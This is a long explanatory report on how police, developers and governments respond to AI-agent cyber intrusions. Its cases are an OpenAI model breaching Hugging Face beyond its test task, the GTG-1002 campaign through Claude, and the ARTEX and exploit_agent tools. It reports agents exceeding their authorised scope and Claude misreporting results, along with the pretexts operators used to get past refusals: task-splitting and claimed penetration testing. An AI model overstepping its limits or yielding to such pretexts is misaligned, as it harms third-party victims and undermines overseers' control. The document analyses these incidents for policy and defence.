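# How a finding of AI autonomy changes what police, developers and governments must do

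## Who responds to a human attacker and who responds to an autonomous system

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. These agents write and run code, log in to online services and look for weaknesses in software. During 2025 and 2026, some of them did these things inside computer systems without the owners' permission. In some cases a criminal or a government had sent the agent. In others nobody had sent it, and it got in while doing another task.

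Police, prosecutors and diplomats respond when a person attacks computers. If an AI agent acted unprompted, its developer (the company that built the model) and whoever was running it must respond first. The compute provider, which rents out the machines the agent runs on, must also act, along with any emergency authority, meaning a public body with legal power to order urgent action such as a shutdown.

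A human-directed campaign is an operation whose target and purpose people chose, even if an agent carried out most of the steps. An autonomous operation is harmful activity that an agent undertook without being asked. Investigators make a finding of autonomy when they conclude that an incident was an autonomous operation. The unsettled period lasts from the discovery of the incident until investigators reach an accepted conclusion either way, which can take days or much longer.

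### One intrusion, two responses

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. Its staff contained the intrusion, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement, as Cameron recounts in *The five-day gap*. They could see that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, but not whose system it was, and they took it for a criminal attack. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that the models involved were its own.

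Suppose Hugging Face had been right about the criminals. Police would open an investigation based on its report. Detectives would copy the logs, ask hosting firms for account records and try to connect the attacking machines to named people. Their goal would be attribution, a conclusion about who is responsible for an operation. Prosecutors could then seek an indictment, most likely under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US statute against hacking. Since June 2026, Executive Order 14409 has directed the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which the intruder used AI, including by "employing AI agents".

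When suspects are abroad and may never be tried, the US government can impose sanctions on them under Executive Order 13694 of 2015. That order at first covered only "significant" attacks, but a later order removed the threshold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration*. If the evidence points to a foreign state, the government may publicly name that state, which is called diplomatic attribution. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the US cyber strategy of March 2026 likewise describes cyberspace as a domain of conflict with adversaries, both states and transnational criminal groups, whom the government must confront and, where necessary, punish.

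All of these steps need a person or a government to target. They are slow, but the delay is acceptable to some extent because an indictment can still be effective a year after the theft.

If nobody directed the agent to attack, responders first have to work out which model it is. The victim's logs may hold clues, such as the accounts and network addresses the agent used, but the developer usually has better evidence because it can search its own records for the same actions at the same times. Somebody therefore has to reach a person at the developer who has the authority to act, and that person stops the agent. The compute provider may also have to switch off machines. Other companies have to cancel any passwords or access keys the agent collected, because a key it copied elsewhere still works after the agent has stopped.

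Then somebody has to warn the other affected organisations, which may not know that anything happened. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched its test records after OpenAI's announcement, it found that its models had got into the production systems of three outside organisations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed.

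Criminal gangs and AI agents both keep attacking until somebody stops them. Police can seize a gang's servers, but when the attacker is an agent, a company can often end the attack, perhaps within minutes, if somebody tells it. Open-weight models are an exception because anybody can download them and run them on their own machines. The developer can't shut these down, so only the machine's owner or the compute provider can stop the run.

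### Who chose the goal and who carried out the steps

Hugging Face knew that an agent had carried out the steps, but it wrongly inferred from the circumstances who had chosen the goal. When people talk about "AI attacks", they often confuse who carried out an attack with who chose its goal, and a victim's evidence is mostly about the former.

In November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about agentic offensive frameworks, software packages that let people hand much of an intrusion over to AI agents. The packages add speed and scale but don't change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target, as Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*. A victim who sees a burst of very fast activity can therefore infer that software is carrying out the intrusion, but can infer very little about who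 wanted it done.

Four situations cover most of the ground.

| Situation | Who chose the harmful goal | Who carried out the steps | Who has to act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses an AI tool | The person | The person, with the tool's help | Police |
| A person gives an agent a criminal goal | The person | The agent | Police; the developer can also close the account |
| An agent exceeds a lawful task | Nobody | The agent | Whoever runs the agent, and its developer |
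| Nobody is running the agent | Nobody, or somebody who no longer controls it | The agent | The compute provider and any emergency authority |

A campaign is human-directed whether a thief asks a chatbot to repair malicious code or a gang gives an agent a list of targets and leaves it to run unsupervised. The gang does less of the work than the thief, but it picks the victims and wants the result, so police can look for the gang as they would any other criminal group.

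An agent that exceeds a lawful task is harder to classify. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that such an agent may act without malicious intent, pursuing its assigned goal by methods beyond its authorised scope. The July 2026 breach was such a case. OpenAI staff had asked their models to hack, to test how well they could do it, but had not asked them to hack Hugging Face. A campaign is human-directed only if people chose its target as well as its purpose, and by that definition the breach was an autonomous operation.

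Some commentators disagreed with the framing. Cohen and colleagues quote the view that this was "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had decided to turn the safeguards down before the test. That seems fair as a comment on blame, but it matters less for handling the emergency, because there was no gang to arrest and OpenAI was the party that could identify and stop its own models.

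Finally, an agent may have nobody running it. Its owner might have abandoned it, or it might have copied itself to machines that its operators do not know about. It might even have started out pursuing a criminal's goal. If it keeps running after the police arrest the criminal, someone still has to find the machines it runs on.

This last situation is a plain case of loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct or stop it. Not everybody uses the phrase that way. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared existing definitions and found that some require only a loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. The playbook proposes three degrees instead:

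- "deviation", which causes some harm but falls below the level at which the US government would count a national event;
- "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain;
- "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction.

Apollo Research argues that each degree calls for different legal duties and responses. If an agent breaks into one company and stops when its developer ends the run, the incident would normally count as a deviation.

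### Why the law asks about intent

Unauthorised access offences generally require that a person intended the access or knew of it. The CFAA is typical. One clause covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information, another requires an intent to defraud, and a third covers anyone who knowingly transmits code and intentionally causes damage. Cohen and colleagues write that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system rather than a person caused the intrusion.

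The law places duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so an agent has no legal duties of its own to breach. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares demanding that AIs follow the law to demanding that cows follow it. Whether an act is a crime can therefore depend on whether a person did it or directed it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes the view that what OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face would probably breach the CFAA if a human had done it. No individual operator had directed the models, however.

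A prosecutor can't easily hold the company liable either. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee committed a wrong, and an AI agent, having no legal duties, strictly cannot commit one. Corporate criminal liability has a similar problem. Because a company has no mind of its own, courts attribute to it the intent of a culpable human who acted for it, but *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that with an autonomous system there may be no human with that intent at the point of action. The paper also warns against the opposite error of blaming the nearest human regardless of how much control that person had. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) uses the term "liability gap" for the growing difficulty of tracing a harmful act back to a user, owner or programmer.

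Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think a company could still face charges after a finding of autonomy, under a different clause of the CFAA. That clause covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A company might be disregarding a known risk if it runs a very capable model on hacking tasks with safeguards deliberately turned off and some route to the internet. The lawyers cite two precedents. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage.

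The argument is weaker than it looks, because recklessness in that clause applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the car, but a company whose model escapes from a sealed test meant it to stay inside. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that taking a large enough risk of access amounts to intending it, or find an employee who knew that the test was not sealed. The CFAA's civil claim has the same limit, because it compensates people for loss "by reason of a violation", and that requires somebody to have committed one. A victim might do better with an ordinary negligence claim, which does not require intent.

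Individual employees can be at fault too. If an employee secretly told the agent to attack, a human directed the campaign and the finding of autonomy was mistaken. An employee who broke company rules by removing a safeguard did not direct the attack, but may still have to answer for the removal. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each such decision before they take it, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it. The record can serve as a defence against a charge of recklessness, and would also show investigators what the company knew.

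Several writers want to change the law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes strict liability, which needs no proof of intent, for users and for those who set an agent its task, where the risk is common knowledge. Developers would be responsible for systemic risks, and the agent would bear no responsibility. The Institute for Law & AI would instead give agents legal duties but no rights, partly so that an agent's conduct could count as a wrong for which its principal must pay. Neither proposal is law. Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US lawmakers and legal experts were still debating whether to use the CFAA, consumer-protection rules or new statutes. Executive Order 14409 covers whoever employed the agent but, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, does not address how to divide responsibility among several contributors.

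### How the United States divides the work

The basic American text is Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), the *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, which President Obama issued in July 2016. It sets out three lines of effort that run at the same time.

In threat response, investigators collect evidence at the victim's site, attribute the attack, link related incidents, find further victims and look for ways to disrupt the threat. The Justice Department leads this work for significant incidents, through the FBI and a joint task force. Asset response is technical help for the victim, such as closing vulnerabilities, limiting the damage and finding others who face the same risk. The Department of Homeland Security leads it, and its agency CISA now does the work. Intelligence support means assessing the threat and identifying what the government does not know. The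 directive gives the lead to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. A private victim handles its own business, legal and public-relations problems, typically without government involvement.

The directive covers autonomous operations. It defines a "cyber incident" as any event on or through a computer network that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers or the information on them, and does not specify who or what must cause the event. The preamble lists malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity. But the directive puts the Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, in charge of threat response for a narrower stated reason, which is that significant incidents "will often involve at least the possibility of a nation-state actor" or some other link to national security.

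PPD-41 appears to still be in force. Presidential directives survive a change of administration unless a later one supersedes them, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), an overview from a privacy research group. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law noted that President Trump left PPD-41 out of the review of response policies in an earlier order on critical infrastructure. In December 2025 the administration was planning to re-examine the directive, including its choice of lead agencies, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025). No public replacement has followed, though presidents need not publish such directives. The plan that puts PPD-41 into practice also dates from 2016, and CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) is a draft update.

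The agencies that share these roles have changed more than the text that assigns them. In August 2025 ODNI announced that it would fold the core functions of the intelligence centre named in PPD-41 into other offices, calling the centre redundant. The Brennan Center reported in 2026 that CISA had lost a third of its staff and had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. CISA was also missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force, as Geller (2026) found in *As the White House touts its AI task force*.

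### The jobs that the division leaves out

Warning others is the best covered of the jobs that an autonomous operation creates, because the FBI and CISA are both responsible for finding other organisations at risk. The FBI's duty of attribution can be stretched to include identifying the model. However, the best evidence may be in a developer's private records, and PPD-41 gives nobody a new right to see them.

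No agency is responsible for contacting the developer. The directive tells officials to work with "affected entities", meaning victims, and a developer whose model did the damage is not a victim. Officials may bring private companies into the coordinating group they form for a significant incident, so they could include the developer once they had identified it.

No one is clearly responsible for stopping the run or cutting off the agent's computers either. PPD-41 includes "courses of action to mitigate the immediate threat" in the FBI's list of tasks, which could be read generously to cover a shutdown. But the directive doesn't change any agency's legal authority, so the FBI would still need a warrant or court order, and those usually depend on a suspected crime. This may not be an obstacle while it is unclear whether a human is directing the attack, because investigators can reasonably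 suspect a crime. A firm finding of autonomy could weaken the FBI's position while the agent is still running. CISA's role is to help victims protect their own systems. It can advise a company to replace stolen passwords, but PPD-41 gives it no power to make a compute provider switch off a machine.

In October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards agency NIST issued the closest official guidance for these jobs, a list of ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) notes that the practices are voluntary.

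Specialists had seen the need earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises from April and June 2025 in which participants worked through a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind the models' capabilities. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked AI incident response playbooks third among the most cost-effective things still to develop. After the July breach, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy research institute IAPS, called for a common alert standard for agent attacks and for agencies able to receive and check developers' reports. Two members of Congress proposed a bill that would let Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", according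 to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors.

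## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic found that somebody was using its Claude models to break into companies and government agencies in several countries. It closed the accounts, and in November it published its findings and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. Claude had done most of the hacking, but people had picked the targets, so the campaign was human-directed. Governments then had to decide whether to hold China responsible.

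### How the operators divided the work

The attackers built a program that ran many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected them to ordinary security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an operator entered a target and the program split the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, so the operators also claimed to work for security firms and to be testing defences.

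Claude surveyed the target's network, looked for a weakness and wrote code to exploit it, then waited for a human operator to approve the break-in. In one sequence that Anthropic reconstructed, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

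Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter announcement. They approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to reach other systems, and the final choice of what data to take.

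The 80 to 90 percent figure seems to leave out the work of building the framework. In an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part and said it took a lot of human labour. He thought the same campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without AI. Claude also made things up, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

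The operators' approvals matter more than the percentage of the work Claude did in deciding who directed the campaign. Anthropic could see the approvals because the operators worked through its service, but a victim would have seen only the traffic, which at times reached several requests a second.

### The evidence for Chinese sponsorship

Showing that people gave the orders was easier than showing whom they worked for. As The Record noted at the time, Anthropic's report did not explain the link to Beijing. The report also did not name the targets.

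Klein later gave CyberScoop some of the reasons. He said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence service. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more that he could not disclose. In December 2025 Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave Congress a similar account, recorded in the hearing transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). He added that the operators kept Chinese lunch breaks, and cited technical evidence from the network they had used to hide their location.

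Office hours are weak evidence because several other countries share China's time zone and a careful impostor could keep a Chinese timetable. The overlap with known groups is much better evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details, so outsiders cannot check it. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus".

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders search their own systems for the same intruder. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with partners. Publishing them would have let other firms compare GTG-1002 with groups they already tracked. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI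 had sped up or how often people had to step in.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could build something in-house, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Later events make their choice look less strange. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 researchers at the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong from which Chinese operators had been using Claude Code with the Chinese model DeepSeek against targets that included the Thai and Afghan governments. Graham gave a simpler explanation, that the attackers used Claude because it was among the best models available.

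Graham also used the campaign to argue for keeping limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic already supported. The attribution may well be right, but a company with a position on China policy is not an ideal sole source for it.

China rejected the accusation. On 14 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report, but he objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking (The Star, *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack*, 2025). Anthropic's report did assert a link to China without supporting it.

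Public attributions can contain much more evidence. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya, destructive malware that had spread around the world in 2017. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the evidence in that indictment, including code reused from earlier operations and infrastructure shared with a 2016 intrusion. Anthropic (2026) gave outsiders more information in its September 2026 threat report, which linked another group of AI-assisted hackers to Midnight Blizzard. Other researchers had already described that Russian group, so readers could compare the claim with existing research.

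### What companies and governments did about it

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic | Detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack |
| The next ten days | Anthropic | Banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities |
| 13 November | Anthropic | Published its report |
| 14 November | China's foreign ministry | Rejected the accusation |
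| 26 November | House Committee on Homeland Security | Asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify |
| 2 December | Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst | Sent questions to the National Cyber Director |
| 17 December | Two House subcommittees | Questioned Graham and three other witnesses |

MeriTalk reported that Senators Hassan and Ernst wrote to Sean Cairncross, the White House official who coordinates cyber policy. They asked him about attacks on government agencies and contractors, whether his office knew of similar cases, and how it would work with AI companies to limit the damage from future attacks.

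All four witnesses at the December hearing came from companies, so the subcommittees had no official to tell them what the government knew. Representative Dale Strong asked what visibility Homeland Security and CISA had when attackers misused AI tools, and Graham did not know. Representative Josh Brecheen wanted to thank the part of Homeland Security that had been working with Anthropic. Graham could not name one but offered to follow up. Graham tests models, and colleagues may have handled those contacts, so these answers don't show that the agencies were idle.

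Several members of Congress spoke as if China's guilt were settled. Representative Seth Magaziner said that the Chinese government had "just launched" the first known AI-powered attack on the United States. But Congress was relying on Anthropic. In its invitation to Anthropic's chief executive, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited only the company's report and a *Wall Street Journal* article about it. Members of Congress cannot make a diplomatic attribution, which usually comes from a foreign ministry or security agency.

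By December 2026 no government appears to have made such an attribution for GTG-1002, brought an indictment or imposed sanctions over the campaign. This judgement rests on the lack of public announcements, and prosecutors can keep both indictments and investigations secret.

The United States was willing to accuse Chinese hackers during 2026. In August it disrupted the hacking platforms of QTFY, a group that sells its services to the Chinese government and others (Kovacs, 2026, *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks*). In October it seized two tools that the group Flax Typhoon had used (Arghire, 2026, *US Disrupts Chinese State-Sponsored Hacking Tools*). Officials may have treated GTG-1002 differently because they had less to seize after Anthropic closed the accounts, or because much of the evidence belonged to a private company.

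An official attribution would have added a second opinion, though governments make mistakes too. The Justice Department first announced that the victims of QTFY's hackers included the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA. Two days later, it changed the text to say that these were targets and that the hackers had breached only some of them, according to *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (Stanciuc, 2026).

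### When hackers' conduct counts as a state's

A government can blame another politically without making a legal claim. To seek reparation or take countermeasures (retaliatory steps that would otherwise be unlawful), it has to show that the conduct was legally attributable to the other state and broke an international obligation.

Most of the rules on whose conduct counts as a state's are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts treat much of their content as customary law, which arises from what states do because they believe the law requires it. Under Article 4, the official conduct of a state's own organs, such as its army or an intelligence service, always counts as the state's. Under Article 8, the conduct of private people counts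 as the state's only if they were in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control, when they carried it out.

Neither article has a "state-sponsored" category, and the public evidence does not settle whether the GTG-1002 operators were officers of the Ministry of State Security or contractors. If they were officers, Article 4 would apply and nobody would need to prove who had ordered which intrusion. If they were contractors, an accuser would have to prove that they acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

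Control is hard to prove. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for the contra rebels' violations only if it had "effective control" of the particular operations in which they took place. Malik and colleagues point out that financing, organising and equipping the rebels was not enough, even together with selecting their targets and planning their operations. An international criminal tribunal proposed a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the International Court declined to adopt it for state responsibility in 2007. Under the stricter test, a state that paid a hacking group would not be responsible for everything the group did. If it gave specific instructions, such as a contract to break into named companies, it would be responsible for those break-ins.

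Even a proven link to China might not establish a breach of international law, which contains no general ban on peacetime spying, although some of the methods spies use can be unlawful. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017) draws on the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, to suggest that an operation against another state's computers may violate its sovereignty. Governments disagree about how far this principle extends, and many of GTG-1002's targets were private companies.

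### Does it matter that an agent did the work?

If Chinese officials did instruct the operators, China's responsibility would probably not change because Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hacking. Article 8 covers persons and groups of persons, and Claude is neither, so an accuser would not have to prove that the state controlled Claude. The operators used Claude as a tool, and the state would be responsible for the intrusions because the operators were acting on its orders. Malik and colleagues reach the same result under Article 4, arguing that when a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, attribution does not depend on who or what executed the attack.

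Others see a gap. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" for operations that AI initiates, partly because the law of armed conflict assumes a human operator. That law's test of direct causation, for example, requires harm to follow from a civilian's act in a single causal step. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) argue that the test fails when the harm comes from decisions a system makes after the person has stepped away.

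The problem does not apply here in quite the same way, because Article 8 has no one-step test and GTG-1002 was not part of an armed conflict. But Saito and colleagues also point out that it matters how specific a goal people gave the system, and that is relevant here. The GTG-1002 operators entered each target and approved the exploitation. If a ministry merely told an agent to gather useful intelligence, it would be much less clear which intrusions the ministry had instructed. Saito and colleagues argue that existing technical AI governance instruments do not record how specific the goal was, so investigators may lack that evidence.

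The case would be harder if the agent had exceeded its instructions, for example if the operators had approved a break-in at one company and Claude had also used a stolen password to enter a supplier's network. If the operators were state officers, the state would very likely still be responsible. The Korean case study cites the *Tallinn Manual* for the rule that an organ's official conduct binds the state even if the organ exceeded its instructions or had none. It would be odd if a state could escape that rule by using less reliable software, though no international court appears to have decided the point.

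For contractors, the state's responsibility depends on how far the agent strayed. The Commission's commentary on Article 8 distinguishes unauthorised conduct that was incidental to the mission from conduct that clearly went beyond it. Entering the supplier's network in search of the same secrets looks incidental. Disabling a hospital's computers during a spying operation does not, and the state could plausibly deny responsibility unless it had effective control of the operation. However, the Commission was writing about people who disobey, and lawyers would be extending its distinction to AI agents, which may stray without their operators having decided anything.

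### If no state directed the agent

If neither state officers nor people acting for a state were behind the agent, Articles 4 and 8 do not attribute its conduct to a state. The injured government may still have a complaint that another state breached its duty of due diligence, which requires a state not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm others.

The leading case is *Corfu Channel*. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. In 1949 the International Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. By the same reasoning, a state that knew an agent was attacking foreign computers from its territory could be responsible if it did nothing, whoever had started the agent.

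It can be easier to show that a state knew of an activity than that it directed it. In September 2026 three US agencies accused Chinese AI developers of copying capabilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Associated Press, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless. Awareness would fall well short of what Article 8 requires, but it is what an accuser has to show under due diligence. The accuser would also have to show that the copying violated its rights, which is far from obvious.

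States disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are among those that have said it does. In their view, *Corfu Channel* states a general rule about territory, with no exemption for computers. Without the rule, a government could tolerate hackers at home and avoid responsibility by never giving them orders.

Britain and Israel have argued that too few states act as though the duty were law. They can point to a 2015 report by a UN group of governmental experts, which lists the idea among voluntary norms that states "should" follow. The United States has never clearly accepted a binding duty either. Some governments also fear they would have to monitor every network on their soil. Supporters reply that the duty applies only to harm a state knows about and requires only feasible measures. The supporters seem right to me about the principle,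 but customary law depends on what states accept, and the doubters include countries whose agreement would matter a great deal.

In AI cases, the duty could fall on a country other than the attacker's. Graham told Congress that the GTG-1002 operators had misused an American model "running on American infrastructure", and that foreign governments were among the targets. Had US officials known of the campaign and let it continue, those governments might have had a complaint against Washington as well as Beijing. Anthropic removed the problem by banning the accounts. The same complaint could arise over an autonomous operation, so a country that hosts much of the world's AI computing has reason to be wary of a binding rule.

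A government under attack may have to act before it knows whether any state was involved. The Korean case study notes that when the origin of an intrusion is unclear, a state may plead necessity. Necessity can excuse a breach of another state's rights, such as disabling a server on its territory, without proof that the other state did anything wrong. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Disabling a server to stop an agent from shutting down a power grid might meet that standard, but doing so to stop a spying campaign like GTG-1002 almost certainly would not.

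## Criminal use of the ARTEX attack tool

The GTG-1002 operators had to build their own attack program, but less than a year later anybody could download one. ARTEX is an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to break into its computers and find weaknesses before criminals do. Its author posted it on GitHub, a website for sharing code, in July 2026. By August criminals were using it to attack organisations.

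An operator installs ARTEX on a server, connects it to a language model and describes a goal in ordinary words. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that agents then turn the goal into commands and carry them out with little further help. The tool works with almost any model, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. When the FBI analysed copies that attackers controlled, it found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. These are capable and cheap, and they showed no obvious resistance when the operator described the job as a penetration test. The GTG-1002 operators had used the same pretext on Claude.

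ARTEX's author, a Chinese security engineer who uses the GitHub account Autumn-27, posted a statement on 8 October. He acknowledged that malicious actors had abused the tool, denied responsibility for their crimes and withdrew the code.

### The official warnings

Security companies issued warnings before the police did. Google published defensive advice in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) on 30 October, two weeks before the FBI issued its first alert on 13 November. The alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), lists ten sectors under attack, including finance, government, defence, healthcare and law. Some intruders had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

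The FBI described two campaigns. In one, thieves took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. In the other, attackers compromised a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other firms' computers, and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Greig reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the ConnectWise attack. Both ordinary thieves and a government's hackers therefore seem to have used the same free tool, so finding ARTEX on a network is weak evidence of which of them is responsible.

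The alert came out during a run of outages that hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks. Officials did not link any of them to ARTEX (Stanton, 2026, *What is ARTEX?*), and several had ordinary technical causes.

CISA followed with an alert dated 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), in which it said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the attackers had hit (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). Otto reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026) that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts at about the same time.

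CISA advised organisations to decide in advance who may take emergency steps during an attack, and to practise saving logs, disk images and the contents of memory. Saving this evidence is easy to neglect when an intruder is moving quickly, because wiping the machine is often the fastest way to remove them. Police need the evidence to find a criminal, and if there isn't one, a developer needs it to check whether its own model was responsible.

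The FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools on 5 December, in FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). "Super intelligence" is simply the label that US agencies now use for AI, as Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, explains. The announcement added law enforcement to the list of targets and described several signs that an agent is at work:

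- it makes decisions faster than a person could;
- when a request fails, it quickly changes the request and tries again;
- it uses newly discovered passwords straight away;
- in ARTEX attacks, it may create accounts within seconds of each other, or leave the word "artex" in file names or in the label a program sends to identify itself.

The FBI also listed 102 internet addresses it had linked to the attacks, but asked organisations to investigate an address before blocking it. Attackers often rent cloud servers for a short time, and the provider may later give the same address to a harmless customer. The list is best treated as a record of past activity, which may help an organisation find an old intrusion in its logs, but a match does not identify who was renting the server at the time.

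Most of these signs would look the same if a company's test agent had strayed. Even the word "artex" shows only that somebody had started the tool, possibly for a lawful test of another company. Kevin Joensen of Baldur Security, a Danish testing firm, ran ARTEX against his own company's website. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes how quickly the tool began looking into other companies that merely resembled the target. An honest tester could therefore set off an intrusion at a company that nobody had asked ARTEX to touch, which would be an autonomous operation under the definition used here. The victim's logs might look the same as those of a bank that thieves had deliberately chosen.

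### What Google meant by "fully automated"

On 16 November Google reported what its analysts believed was the first cyberattack that AI had run from beginning to end. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) presents the case as part of a wider move from prompting chatbots to using teams of agents. The system, which Google called exploit_agent, monitored widely used software for security fixes, identified the flaw each fix had repaired, and then wrote and launched an attack on that flaw. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that no person approved any step. This made exploit_agent more autonomous than the system used by GTG-1002, whose operators had approved each break-in.

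People were still behind it. A configuration file had comments in Russian marking where the system's user should enter the access keys for "auto-exploitation". Another script deleted the back doors that rival hackers had left on the same machines, which suggests that the owner wanted sole access. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. This narrow range suggests that somebody chose the targets, although Google has not published a target list or an instruction that would prove it.

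"Fully automated" means only that software carried out the steps. Even if the operators had named only a country and let exploit_agent pick the websites, the campaign would not have been an autonomous operation, because somebody built exploit_agent to break into other people's websites, gave it the access it needed and switched it on.

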